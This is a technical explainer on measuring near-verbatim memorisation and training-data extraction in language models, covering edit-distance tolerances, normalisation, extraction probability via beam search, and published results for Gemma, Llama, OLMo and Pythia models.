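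With a 10% limit, the village article passes when distance is measured in tokens and fails when it is measured in characters. The sea snail article, which has the wrong section, does the reverse, so neither unit is consistently stricter. Counting characters gives more weight to long words and very little to a wrong digit, although a wrong year may be the most important error in the passage. Counting tokens gives a wrong year the same weight as a missing comma.

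Tokens suit a standard test on a single model, because the model generates a fixed number of them and its probabilities apply to them. Characters or words are better for comparing models with different tokenisers, since the same change may affect one token in one model and three in another. Words are the easiest unit to explain to non-specialists, but the tester has to decide, for example, whether "honey-comb" is one word or two. Splitting text into words also requires extra software for languages written without spaces, such as Chinese.

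### Cleaning the texts first

Testers who want to ignore trivial differences altogether usually normalise both texts before comparing them, for example by converting them to lower case, replacing every run of spaces and line breaks with a single space, using one style of quotation mark and dash, or removing punctuation. Barbero and colleagues removed the special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's in chat data, since these are not part of the text.

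Formatting differences can hide many copies from an edit-distance measure. Cooper and colleagues examined outputs from Llama 2 that were more than five token edits from the target but still likely enough to count as extracted. In most cases the model had clearly memorised the passage, but differences in punctuation and formatting had inflated the distance.

They also compared a limit of five token edits with a minimum BLEU score of 0.75 on passages from *Winnie the Pooh*, using Llama 2 70B. A passage counted as extracted under either criterion if the outputs that met it had a combined probability of at least one in a thousand. They extracted 889 passages under both criteria, another 123 under BLEU alone, and six under edit distance alone. For the 123, the outputs mostly differed from the target in line breaks, punctuation styles, simplified characters and slight changes in word order. Many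 of these outputs were 6 to 15 edits from the target, and some of the passages had a combined probability above one half.

Normalising would probably recover many of those 123 passages, but not those with changed word order. The researchers didn't test this. The six passages that BLEU missed contained small changes to unusual text, such as different capitals in made-up words. Lower-casing would remove some of those changes too.

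Normalising also removes differences that matter. Removing punctuation turns "1.50" into "150", and lowercasing turns "US" into "us". In Python, indentation determines what a program does, so two pieces of code that look identical after normalising may behave differently. A stray comma can also be evidence of which edition of a book a model trained on.

Normalising also does not undo the effect of cutting the texts to equal length. With punctuation removed, the Gatsby target has seven words and the output has eight, so "current" still counts as one edit, although the missing comma no longer does. Normalising also shortens the texts, which makes each remaining edit a larger share of the total length.

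It is therefore best to calculate the distance on the original text first and report the normalised result separately. For prose, merging repeated spaces and standardising quotation marks and dashes is fairly safe. Removing all punctuation or capitalisation changes the text more, and is usually a mistake for code.

### The procedure

The function below returns the Levenshtein distance if it is within the limit, and "too far" otherwise. It uses the simpler version of Ukkonen's band, which also works for texts of different lengths. Positions in the two texts start at 1, and positions in a row of the table start at 0.

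```
function distance_within(target, output, limit):
    m = length(target)
    n = length(output)
    if |m - n| > limit: return "too far"

    previous = [0, 1, 2, ..., n]
    for i = 1 to m:
        current = n + 1 cells, all set to infinity
        if i <= limit: current[0] = i
        for j = max(1, i - limit) to min(n, i + limit):
            cost = 0 if target[i] == output[j], else 1
            current[j] = min(previous[j] + 1,
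                             current[j-1] + 1,
                             previous[j-1] + cost)
        if min(current) > limit: return "too far"
        previous = current

    if previous[n] <= limit: return previous[n]
    return "too far"
```

To test a passage, a program chooses the unit and any cleaning, then turns a percentage tolerance into a whole number of edits:

```
target = split_into_units(clean(training_suffix))
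output = split_into_units(clean(model_output))
limit  = floor(tolerance * length(target))
result = distance_within(target, output, limit)
near_verbatim = (result != "too far")
```

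## Choosing how many edits to allow, and what published rates show

Using the function above requires choosing an edit limit. Google, which has published the longest series of near-verbatim rates, allows an edit distance of up to 10%. In a 50-token suffix, that is five edits, enough for five replaced tokens, or for two dropped tokens and one replaced token when the test cuts both texts to the same length.

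### Where the 10% comes from

Google DeepMind's *Gemma* (2024), the report on the first Gemma family of open models, uses the 10% limit without giving a reason. It cites Ippolito and colleagues for the idea of approximate memorisation, but their cutoff was a BLEU score. Lee and colleagues had earlier used a similarity of 0.8, which allows about twice as many edits.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (2024), a study of coding models trained on human feedback, comes closest to justifying the 10% cutoff. It reports that a distance of 10% was small enough for the researchers to be confident that a match came from memorisation, and notes that Google used the same cutoff. This is a reason to trust the outputs that pass, but not to prefer 10% to 8% or 15%.

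Their test also differed from Google's. They dropped targets shorter than ten tokens, along with any example whose target resembled the prompt, since a model could copy that target from the prompt. They slid a window of the target's length along the output, one character at a time, and took the smallest edit distance. This finds a copy that starts late in the output, which a comparison from the first token would miss.

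The 10% limit is a convention, like the 5% significance level in statistics, and is useful mainly because other people use it too. It was not derived by comparing outputs known to be copied with outputs known not to be and finding the edit distance that best separates the two.

### The rates in Google's reports

For the first Gemma models, Google DeepMind sampled 10,000 documents from each corpus in the training data and prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of each document. Allowing an edit distance of up to 10%, instead of requiring an exact match, raised the amount of text counted as memorised by roughly 50%, and the increase was similar for every type of data. The stated aim was to catch paraphrases, but this threshold seems likely to miss most of them, since few paraphrases keep 45 of 50 tokens.

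Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) reports memorisation rates below 0.1%. Allowing an edit distance of up to 10% raised the rates much less than it had for the first Gemma, and didn't change them for some data sources. Even Gemma 2's near-verbatim rate was far below the first Gemma's exact rate.

A year later the gap between the two rates was much wider. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a relative increase from exact to approximate memorisation of "roughly 24x on average", although the Gemma 3 models memorised less than all earlier ones. Google also tested its Gemini 2.5 models in 2025, using more than 700,000 documents. It gave no ratio of approximate to exact memorisation for them, but reported 1.5 for Gemma and 14 for Gemini 1.5.

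*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Gemma model trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single training example can affect the model. The test found no memorisation in about a million samples, even though the model used Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe. If the samples were independent, the true rate is very probably below three in a million.

The series then stops, because Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), published in July, gives no memorisation rates. It mentions only that Google filtered the training data to reduce the risk of recitation.

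| Model | Sample | Approximate compared with exact | Unit of distance | Does "approximate" include exact matches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (2024) | 10,000 documents per corpus | about 50% more | not stated | implied |
| Gemma 2 (2024) | size not stated | smaller increase, sometimes none | not stated | yes |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | size not stated | about 24 times | not stated | not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | over 700,000 documents | no figure | not stated | not stated |
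| VaultGemma (2025) | about 1 million samples | nothing detected | not stated | makes no difference |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | no test reported | no figure | – | – |

The unit is probably tokens, because the reports define an exact match in tokens. But Ippolito and colleagues, whom several of the reports cite, measured edit distance in characters. Whether an output falls within the edit limit can depend on the unit, as it does for the article about the Polish village.

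The last column matters most when the ratio is small. Suppose a model's approximate rate is 1.5 times its exact rate. If the approximate rate includes exact matches, the looser test finds 1.5 times as much text as the exact test. If it excludes them, the two rates add up to 2.5 times the exact rate. For a ratio of 24, the same ambiguity only changes the total from 24 to 25 times the exact rate. The Gemma 2 report explains that a missing bar in its chart means the two rates are equal, which implies that its approximate rate includes exact matches.

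### Why 50% and 24 times are not comparable

A ratio grows as its denominator approaches zero. The invented figures below are for two models, each tested on a million passages.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 10,000 | 10 |
| Near-verbatim matches, including exact ones | 15,000 | 240 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 24 |
| Passages that only the looser test finds | 5,000 | 230 |

Model B has the higher ratio, at 24 times, but Model A produces more than sixty times as many near-verbatim copies. A higher ratio therefore doesn't mean that a model copies more.

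Small counts also make the ratio unstable. If the expected number of exact matches is ten, chance could produce five or eighteen. With the other 230 matches unchanged, the ratio would be 47 with five exact matches and about 14 with eighteen.

Averaging can make this worse. Gemma 3 comes in four sizes, and Google does not explain in the report how it averaged them. Four models with invented ratios of 4, 4, 4 and 84 would also average 24. Google shows the underlying rates mainly in charts with a logarithmic axis, so readers cannot easily recover the numbers to check.

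Still, the two figures suggest that exact matching misses a larger share of near-verbatim output in the newer models. If both are ratios that include exact matches, it missed about a third for Gemma and about 96% for Gemma 3. One possible reason is that developers remove exact repeats from their training data more thoroughly than near-duplicates. Another is that predictable text, such as lists and templates, makes up more of what passes the edit-distance threshold once real memorisation is rare. Only a test on unseen text could show whether this is happening. The reports do not test either explanation.

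### Other developers, other measures

Developers outside Google often use different measures. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a family of open Swiss models, uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest common subsequence. ROUGE-L in its usual form is the same as Indel similarity.

The Apertus developers inserted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, into the training data up to 128 times. They then prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens and compared the next 500 with the original. The average score was about 0.18, the same as for unrelated Gutenberg texts. (Unrelated texts score above zero because words like "the" and "of" occur in both.)

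A graded measure suits these models because their developers trained them with Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens so that the model never learns to predict them. A model trained this way could get only the skipped tokens wrong and reproduce everything else, and an exact-match test would find nothing. However, averaging the scores can hide rare memorisation. If the models had reproduced one passage in a hundred perfectly, the average would have risen only from 0.18 to 0.19.

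In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) tested a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. They split 965 training documents in half, prompted the model with the first half of each, and compared its continuation with the second half using word-level edit distance and chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping sequences of characters and words. Most continuations differed clearly from the originals. They set no cutoff for memorisation, but read the documents that scored above 45 on chrF++.

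Of these 51, 23 were parallel translations, 13 were code and 6 were mathematics, all of which are fairly predictable. The rest were ordinary documents, and their similar scores had different causes. An Estonian medical text had occurred several times in the training data, also in translation. Four texts of about 75 words merely shared a topic with the model's output. In the English and French documents, the model had copied boilerplate such as web page headers and then written about something else.

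Comparing half-documents can miss short copied passages. If a model copies the first 50 words of a 1,000-word text and then diverges, the overall edit distance is almost as large as for unrelated text, though the standard 50-token test would probably catch the copy.

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of Portuguese web text, partly avoids this problem by also counting consecutive matching words. More than 99% of samples had six or fewer consecutive matches. But one changed word ends a run of matches, so this count can miss the same near-copies that an exact-match test misses.

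*Quantifying Memorization and Detecting Training Data of Pre-trained Language Models* (2024) measures edit distance in characters for Japanese, which has no spaces between words. The researchers prompted models with the free part of newspaper articles and compared the output with the paywalled part.

None of these results can be converted into a rate at a 10% edit threshold. A distance measured in words differs from one measured in tokens, and an average score does not show how many passages came close to the original.

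### Keeping the distance as a score

A cutoff also throws information away. At 10%, an output with six edits counts the same as one with 45. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Memorization Law*, avoid this by using the edit distance itself as the memorisation score, so a higher score means a worse copy. In their experiments on OLMo models, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the entropy of the training text, a measure of how varied and unpredictable it is. In a later version, *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*, they emphasise that this relationship appears when they measure sets of passages, and that single passages do not give a reliable result.

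A graded score works well for comparing how easily different texts are memorised, but less well for measuring how much a model has memorised. The difference between 2 and 7 edits in 50 tokens is informative about copying, but one between 38 and 43 probably reflects only how many common words happen to line up. Low-entropy text is also easier to predict without having seen it, so the straight line may partly reflect prediction rather than memorisation.

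### One edit can matter more than another

Edit distance gives every edit the same weight. *Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (2023) has an example in which a model reproduces a training sentence containing a person's name, address and phone number, but changes "187 bob street" to "187 queen street". The output has a BLEU score of 84.92%, and the researchers use it to show what an exact-match test misses. It is a very close copy of the sentence, but the wrong street name makes it useless as a leak of the address.

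The sentence has 19 tokens, counting words and punctuation marks, so getting the street wrong gives a distance of about 5%. If the model instead gets the street right but the last digit of the phone number wrong, the distance is again 5%, or about 1% when measured in characters. The BLEU score rises to 94% because the error comes at the very end. Leaving out a comma also counts as one edit, though it changes none of the facts.

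The opposite mistake, missing a real leak, is worse for privacy. The output "Alice green, phone 226284" is 14 edits from the original, a distance of 74%, so no sensible tolerance would count it as memorised, even though it discloses the whole phone number.

This limits what Google's privacy checks can show. Google looked for personal information in the outputs it had classified as memorised, and found none for Gemma 3. The search covered only outputs that had passed the 10% test, so it could not have found a shortened leak like this one. It could still flag a phone number with a wrong digit, because the software looks for anything that resembles personal data.

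The tolerance should therefore depend on the purpose of the test. For private data, the name or number should match exactly, and the words around it hardly matter. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) lists a criterion like this, where an output counts as memorised if it shares a predefined keyword with the training passage. The keywords have to be specific, such as a phone number, because a common surname would turn up in many unrelated outputs.

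For copied prose, small changes to punctuation and spelling make little difference, and a 10% limit may be too strict. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses a looser limit to test whether models have memorised well-known riddles. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words, converted the output to lower case, removed punctuation, and required a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.8. For texts of equal length, that allows up to one word in five to differ. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reached that score on 43% of the 30 riddles. Qwen3.5 397B reached it on only one, although it closely paraphrased many others.

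To compare a new model with Google's published results, 10% is the right choice simply because Google used it.

### Choosing and reporting a tolerance

A tester can choose the edit limit after running the model. The limit does not affect the outputs, so one run is enough to compare many limits.

1. Run the distance function once with a generous limit, such as 30 edits for a 50-token suffix, and store the result for every passage.
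2. For each tolerance ε from 0 to 30, count the passages with a distance of ε or less.
3. Read a random sample of outputs just inside the limit under consideration, and another just outside it.
4. Choose the tolerance, then measure the final rate on passages that played no part in the choice.

Step 2 produces a curve. These invented counts are for 10,000 passages:

| Tolerance (edits) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
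|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages counted | 60 | 72 | 95 | 140 | 190 | 260 | 1,900 |
| Ratio to exact matches | 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 32 |

The jump between 1 and 2 is typical of a test that cuts texts to equal length, because a dropped comma then counts as two edits. The steep rise at the end is a sign that unrelated text has started to pass. The curve has no obvious bend in between, so it is enough to rule out a tolerance of 30, but choosing between 5 and 10 requires reading the outputs.

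Cooper and colleagues read outputs that were more than five edits from their targets and found that some were clearly memorised but had different punctuation or formatting. A handful of others were near-verbatim copies of a different passage in the same book. No edit limit would catch these, because the test compared them with the wrong passage. Barbero and colleagues also read examples to choose a cutoff, in their case for a score that compares meaning, and published random samples at several thresholds so that readers could judge the choice.

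A published rate should come with the whole curve, so that a reader who needs a different tolerance can look it up. The report should also give:

- the unit of distance, and the length it is divided by
- the lengths of the prefix and the target suffix, and whether the test cuts both texts to equal length
- any normalisation
- the number of passages tested, and how the tester chose them
- the exact-match rate as a number, and whether the near-verbatim rate includes it.

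It should also be clear what each percentage is a share of. The Gemma 2 report puts lower-severity personal information at 0.00026% of memorised data, or about one memorised output in 385,000. At a memorisation rate of 0.1%, a test would need about 385 million passages to find one such output. The figure is more likely to be a share of everything the model generated, in which case personal information would be at least a thousand times more common among memorised outputs than reported.

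## Measuring the probability of any near-verbatim output

Even with a tolerance of 10%, the standard test checks only one greedy output per passage. That output may differ from the training text even though many sampled outputs are copies, or it may be a perfect copy that users rarely see when outputs are sampled. For example, if every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 90%, greedy decoding reproduces the passage, but sampling does so only about once in 200 attempts.

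Measuring the probability of a match avoids both problems. This is cheap for exact matches and much harder for near-verbatim ones.

### The probability of the exact text

Let *q* be the probability that a sampled output is identical to the target suffix, whose tokens are *s*₁ to *s*₅₀. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, each given the prefix and the part of the suffix before it:

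*q* = P(*s*₁ | prefix) × P(*s*₂ | prefix, *s*₁) × … × P(*s*₅₀ | prefix, *s*₁, …, *s*₄₉)

A tester can calculate *q* without generating any text. The tester runs the model once on the whole passage, both prefix and suffix. At each position, the model produces a probability for every possible next token, and the tester looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the model always predicts each token from the correct text rather than its own output. This takes about as much computation as generating one greedy output, and usually less time because the model processes all the positions at once.

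The result depends on the sampling method. Hayes and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues mostly use top-k sampling with *k* = 40, which sets the probability of every token outside the 40 most likely to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If any token of the target is outside the top 40 at its position, *q* is exactly zero.

### How many attempts it takes

A user who doesn't get the passage on the first attempt can try again. Hayes and colleagues therefore call a passage (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* independent attempts have a probability of at least *p* of producing the exact suffix at least once.

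One attempt fails with probability 1 − *q*, and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The passage therefore meets the definition if 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ ≥ *p*, which is the same as

*n* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − *q*)

For example, the Pythia 12B passage that greedy decoding missed at the 37th token has a *q* of 16.2%. A user needs about six attempts on average to get it, and 14 for a 90% chance of getting it at least once. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by sampling 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched.

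They don't recommend particular values of *n* and *p*, because these depend on the text. Even a low *p* may be too high for a phone number, since someone who gets several candidates can find out which one is real. The value of *p* hardly matters for a stock phrase. A company that limits how often users can query its model can set *n* to that limit.

The definition was applied to 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of company emails in the Pile. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B. With unlimited attempts using top-k sampling, the rate levelled off at 9.04%, because top-k sampling gives the remaining passages zero probability. For Pythia 12B, the two rates were 3.07% and 16.07%.

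With few attempts, however, the greedy rate was too high. When a passage counted only if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needed about 17 attempts per passage to reach the greedy rate, and about 169 when the required chance was 99.9%. The greedy rate can therefore understate what an attacker could extract with many attempts, and it can overstate what an ordinary user is likely to see.

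The greedy rate can also rank models in the wrong order. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo always had the higher extraction rate for the same *n* and *p*.

The tolerant version of the definition adds a third number, the tolerance ε. A passage is (ε, *n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* attempts have a probability of at least *p* of producing an output within ε of the suffix. The formula stays the same, except that *q* becomes the probability that a single attempt produces any near-verbatim output. One pass through the model is not enough to compute this probability.

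### Adding up the near-verbatim outputs

Cooper and colleagues define the near-verbatim extraction probability as the sum of the probabilities of all outputs within the tolerance:

*q*(ε) = the sum of P(*v* | prefix) over every output *v* that has the same length as the target suffix and is at most ε edits from it

The probabilities can be added because each attempt produces only one output. When ε = 0, the sum contains only the exact text and equals *q*. A passage counts as extracted if *q*(ε) is at least τ = 0.001, or one attempt in a thousand.

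Their main example is the sentence from *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". They gave Llama 1 13B the first 25 tokens and compared its outputs with the remaining 32. These were the three most probable outputs:

| Output | Probability | Levenshtein distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | 0.1477 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact text | 0.1431 | 0 | 0 |
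| Third most probable | 0.0671 | 2 | 22 |

The three outputs differ only in punctuation. The standard test scores this passage 0 because the greedy output is one edit from the original. The model produces the exact text with probability 0.1431, and one of the three outputs with probability 0.3579. The third output would fail a test based on Hamming distance.

A fuller search returned 800 outputs and found a total probability of 0.468 within one edit and 0.716 within five. The ten most probable outputs account for 0.571 of the 0.716. Sampling from this model with this prompt produces the exact text about one time in seven, and a copy within five edits at least five times in seven.

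### Why the sum is hard to calculate

Calculating the probability of every output within the tolerance is impractical because there are too many of them. Llama 1 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each of the 50 tokens in a suffix has 31,999 possible replacements. That gives 50 × 31,999 = 1,599,950 outputs with one substitution. Two substitutions can fall in 1,225 pairs of positions, which gives 1,225 × 31,999², or about 1.25 trillion outputs. Insertions and deletions add more. Nearly all of these outputs, such as a passage in which "jazz" replaces "the", have almost no probability, but each would need its own pass through the model.

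The other obvious method is to sample many outputs and count the matches. If the near-verbatim probability is *q*(ε), then *M* samples all miss with probability (1 − *q*(ε))ᴹ. To keep this below some small value δ, the tester needs

*M* ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − *q*(ε))

This is the formula for the number of attempts again, with δ = 1 − *p*. Cooper and colleagues calculate the number of samples needed to see at least one match:

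| Near-verbatim probability | 50% chance of a match | 95% chance | 99.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 29 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 528 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 5,296 |

A single match shows that a near-copy is possible, but it is poor evidence of how probable a near-copy is. The standard error of the estimated probability is √(*q*(ε)(1 − *q*(ε))/*M*). When *q*(ε) is small, reducing the standard error to 10% of *q*(ε) takes about 100/*q*(ε) samples, which would produce 100 matches on average. If *q*(ε) is at the threshold of 0.001, that is 100,000 samples for a single passage.

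Cooper and colleagues also tried sampling on a *Gatsby* passage that has a near-verbatim probability of about 0.01 in Llama 2 7B. After 30 samples, the 95% confidence interval ran from zero to more than 0.10. The estimate stabilised only after thousands of samples.

### A search for the most probable outputs

Their solution is a version of beam search, a method from the 1970s that builds several outputs at once and keeps only the most probable. They call it top-k constrained beam search. With *k* = 40 and room for 20 partial outputs, it works like this:

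1. Run the model on the prefix, take the 40 most probable next tokens, and keep the best 20 as partial outputs.
2. Extend each partial output with its own 40 most probable next tokens. This gives 800 candidates.
3. Multiply each partial output's probability by that of its new token, using the same rescaled probabilities as top-k sampling.
4. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the other 780.
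5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 up to the last token, where all 800 candidates stay.
6. Measure the edit distance between each finished output and the target suffix, and add up the probabilities of those within the tolerance.

As a small example with invented probabilities, suppose that the prefix is "So we beat on", the target suffix is the three tokens ", boats against", and the search considers two next tokens at a time and keeps two partial outputs.

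| Step | Candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "," 0.60; "boats" 0.40 | both |
| 2 | ", boats" 0.54; "boats against" 0.32; "boats on" 0.08; ", like" 0.06 | the first two |
| 3 | ", boats against" 0.486; "boats against the" 0.304; ", boats upon" 0.054; "boats against a" 0.016 | all four |

With a tolerance of one edit, the exact text and ", boats upon" both count as near-verbatim, and their probabilities add up to 0.54. The true value may be higher, because the search discarded ", like" at the second step and so never reached ", like against", which is also within one edit.

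The result is always a lower bound. Every output in the sum is within the tolerance, its probability is exact, and no sequence of tokens is counted twice, so the only possible error is that the search misses some outputs that should count.

We can also get an upper bound by assuming that everything the search discarded would have matched. In the example, the discarded candidates have a total probability of 0.14, so the upper bound is 0.68. In real searches, this bound is usually too high to be useful.

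### Dropping hopeless candidates early

The basic search uses some of its 20 places for candidates that can no longer match. A second version checks the edit distance at every step. For each partial output, it stores one row of the edit-distance table and drops the candidate once every value in the row is above the tolerance. In the example, it would drop "boats on" at the second step but not ", like".

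The search ends if no candidates are left. It can also stop if every partial output has a probability below 0.001/800. At most 800 outputs can contribute to the final sum, so the total then can't reach 0.001.

These checks need no extra runs of the model, and they often raise the lower bound because they make room for better candidates. They don't always raise it, because a candidate that takes a free place may push out a useful one and then fail the distance check itself. They also require the tester to choose the tolerance in advance. The basic search returns outputs that the tester can score at any tolerance, so it is better for a report that shows the whole curve.

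Cooper and colleagues compare costs by the number of tokens that the model processes for a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix:

| Method | Tokens processed |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 99 |
| Beam search with 20 places | 1,030 |
| 3,000 samples | 147,050 |
| 100,000 samples | 4,900,050 |

The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 random samples. If a passage has a near-verbatim probability of 0.01, there is only an 18% chance that 20 samples will include at least one match.

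### What the search finds and what it misses

A search that discards almost everything still works for memorised text because a probable 50-token output must consist almost entirely of probable tokens. To reach a total probability of 0.001, an output can contain at most nine tokens with a probability of 0.5 or less, since 0.5¹⁰ is already below 0.001. The other 41 or more each have a probability above 0.5, so each must be the most probable token at its position. Such an output is likely to stay near the top of the ranking throughout the search.

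The basic search always finds an output whose probability is more than 1/21, or about 4.8%. It would drop such an output only if 20 other candidates were at least as probable, and the 21 probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

Most near-verbatim outputs are less probable than this, so the search may miss them. The main risk is a passage whose probability is spread over many variants. A thousand slightly different copies, each with probability one in a million, would together reach the threshold of 0.001. The search might keep none of them, and it could never return more than 800.

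For the *Gatsby* passage in Llama 2 7B, the lower bound was 89.4% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. This is reassuring, but the result covers only one passage, for which the probability of a near-copy is ten times the threshold.

The search misses much more at very low probabilities. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how much of *The Da Vinci Code* Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce in 50-token passages, each prompted with the 50 tokens before it. When a match had to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 attempts, exact matches covered 12.3% of the book, and outputs within five edits covered at least 18.7%. With about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, exact matches covered 68.5% and near-verbatim outputs only 51.5%.

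Every exact copy is also within five edits, so the true near-verbatim figure must be at least 68.5%. The search therefore missed at least 17% of the book. This matters for anyone who uses very low probabilities as evidence of memorisation. It has little effect on practical extraction, because no one could make enough attempts to produce the missed text.

The tester can partly remedy this by calculating the probability of the exact text in one pass and adding it to the sum if the search has not already found that text. The result is still a valid lower bound, and it is never lower than the exact-match probability.

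### How much the near-copies add

Cooper and colleagues applied the search to OLMo 2 and Llama 2, with 50-token prefixes, 50-token suffixes and a tolerance of five edits. When they tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages, greedy decoding reproduced 61 exactly. Allowing five edits added 101 passages to that count, and measuring probability instead of using greedy decoding added at least 81. Making both changes added at least 196, more than the two separate gains combined. The probability-based rates were higher than the greedy rates at every tolerance and for all three model sizes, and the gap widened as the models grew.

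Some passages in *The Great Gatsby* also reached the threshold only when near-copies were counted: 76 for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For the 70B model, 1,289 of these passages had an exact-match probability of zero. One of them is the "full of money" passage with the stray space, which has a near-verbatim probability of at least 0.777.

Many of the 1,606 passages were well above the threshold. Their average near-verbatim probability was 0.086, and the highest was 0.863.

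The 21-fold increase from 76 to 1,606 mostly reflects how much more of the book the larger model has memorised, as the total number of extracted passages rose from 240 to 4,324. The share that only near matching finds, and that an exact-match test would therefore miss, is somewhat larger for the 70B model (37%) than for the 7B model (32%).

The passage counts also need some caution, because a single memorised paragraph can add many passages to the count. The published percentages imply that the researchers tested about 11,000 passages of 100 tokens each, and a novel of about 50,000 words is far too short for that unless the passages overlap heavily.

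Counting near-copies also raises the measured probability of extracting passages that an exact-match test already finds. In the 70B model, near-copies added at least 0.1 to the probability for about a third of all extracted passages. An exact-match test would find some of these passages but underestimate how often users would see them or near-copies of them.

### How much of the probability belongs to the exact text

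The verbatim share is the probability of the exact text divided by the near-verbatim probability. In the "careless people" example, it is 0.1431/0.7155, or 20%. A share of 100% means that the search found no near-copies, and 0% means that it found only near-copies.

For *The Great Gatsby*, the median share was 27.5% in Llama 2 7B, and it fell substantially as the models grew. It fell mainly because the 70B model added thousands of new passages, which had a median share of only 12.9%. Many passages that a smaller model produced only as near-copies were extractable word for word from a larger one, so the lower median does not mean that the larger models reproduced the same passages less accurately.

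The pattern was different for OLMo 2 on Wikipedia, where the median share rose slightly with model size but stayed very low. In the 7B model it was 0.03%, and nearly half of the extracted passages had no chance of appearing word for word. For Pythia models on the Enron emails, the share rose sharply with size.

Cooper and colleagues leave the causes to future work. For now, no fixed factor converts an exact-match probability into a near-verbatim one. The true shares may be lower than these figures because the search can miss near-copies, which makes the denominator too small.

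### Counting the tokens a model gets wrong

A cheaper way to measure partly memorised text is to count the tokens that the model would get wrong. Chen and Shokri, in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (2026), call their version *k*/*n*-correction. For a suffix of *n* tokens, *k* is the number of positions at which the correct token is not the model's first choice, given the correct text up to that point. (This *k* has nothing to do with the one in top-k sampling.)

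They illustrate it with an invented identity number, 123 456 789. Given everything up to the 6, a model outputs "666" instead of "789". All three digits are wrong, but if someone corrects the first one to 7, the model continues with 8 and 9. So *k* is 1, although the edit distance is 3.

The two measures differ because edit distance compares the target with an output in which one wrong token can lead to many others. In *k*/*n*-correction, the tester replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model continues. The Pythia 12B passage with the missed 37th token has a *k* of 1, but its greedy output is eight edits from the target. The measures agree on exact copies, since greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly when *k* is 0.

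A low *k* does not guarantee that the model is likely to output the passage. When *k* is 1, sampling will often produce the missed token if its probability is 40%, but top-40 sampling will never produce it if it ranks outside the top 40. Inferring a low *k* from a high probability is safer, since a 50-token suffix with a probability of at least 0.001 can't have a *k* above nine.

Chen and Shokri measured *k* for the last ten tokens of 1,000 training passages from each of seven parts of the Pile. For Pythia 6.9B, *k* was 0 for an average of 10.5% of passages, 1 for 8.2%, and 2 for 10.6%. The results varied widely by type of text. *k* was 0 for more than 40% of the computer code passages, but 4 to 6 for most passages from the discussion site Hacker News.

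They also tried to extract the passages with a *k* of 1 or 2. At each step, their method considers the 20 most probable tokens and favours those to which the model gives a much higher probability than a small model from the same family does. They reasoned that the small model has memorised less, so a large difference may point to memorised text. On Pythia 6.9B, the method recovered on average 9.1% of the suffixes with a *k* of 1 and 0.2% of those with a *k* of 2. However, it reproduced only 87.1% of the suffixes that greedy decoding gets completely right.

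The method recovered some of the suffixes with a *k* of 1, none of which greedy decoding would have recovered. But it missed more than 90% of them, even though each had only one token to correct.

Chen and Shokri describe all the passages with a *k* above 0, 89.5% of the total, as partially memorised. Their evidence doesn't support this, because a language model can guess several of the next ten tokens in ordinary prose it has never seen, and they give no comparable figures for unseen text. Even complete matches are weak evidence of memorisation at this length, since Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token suffixes from unseen Wikipedia articles about a quarter as often as those from its training data.

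## Measuring near-verbatim copying in book-length outputs

The tests so far compare passages of about 50 tokens. Some models can continue a book for thousands of words, and a single edit distance is a poor measure of copying in outputs of that length.

In one experiment, Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated 167,153 words when researchers had it continue *The Hobbit*, which has 95,343 words. The output contained about 70% of the novel in long, nearly exact stretches. But it was 71,810 words longer than the novel, so turning one text into the other takes at least 71,810 edits, or 75% of the novel's length. In the same experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 copied more than 3,000 words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and then refused to continue. The edit distance between its output and the full book is at least 94% of the book's length. An unrelated novel of the right length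 could have a smaller distance just because it shares common words with the book.

A skipped chapter, a repeated passage or a detour into a different story each adds its whole length to the edit distance. A chapter in the wrong place can add twice its length, because it has to be deleted in one place and inserted in another. The total doesn't show whether a model made thousands of small mistakes or copied most of the book perfectly and left out two chapters.

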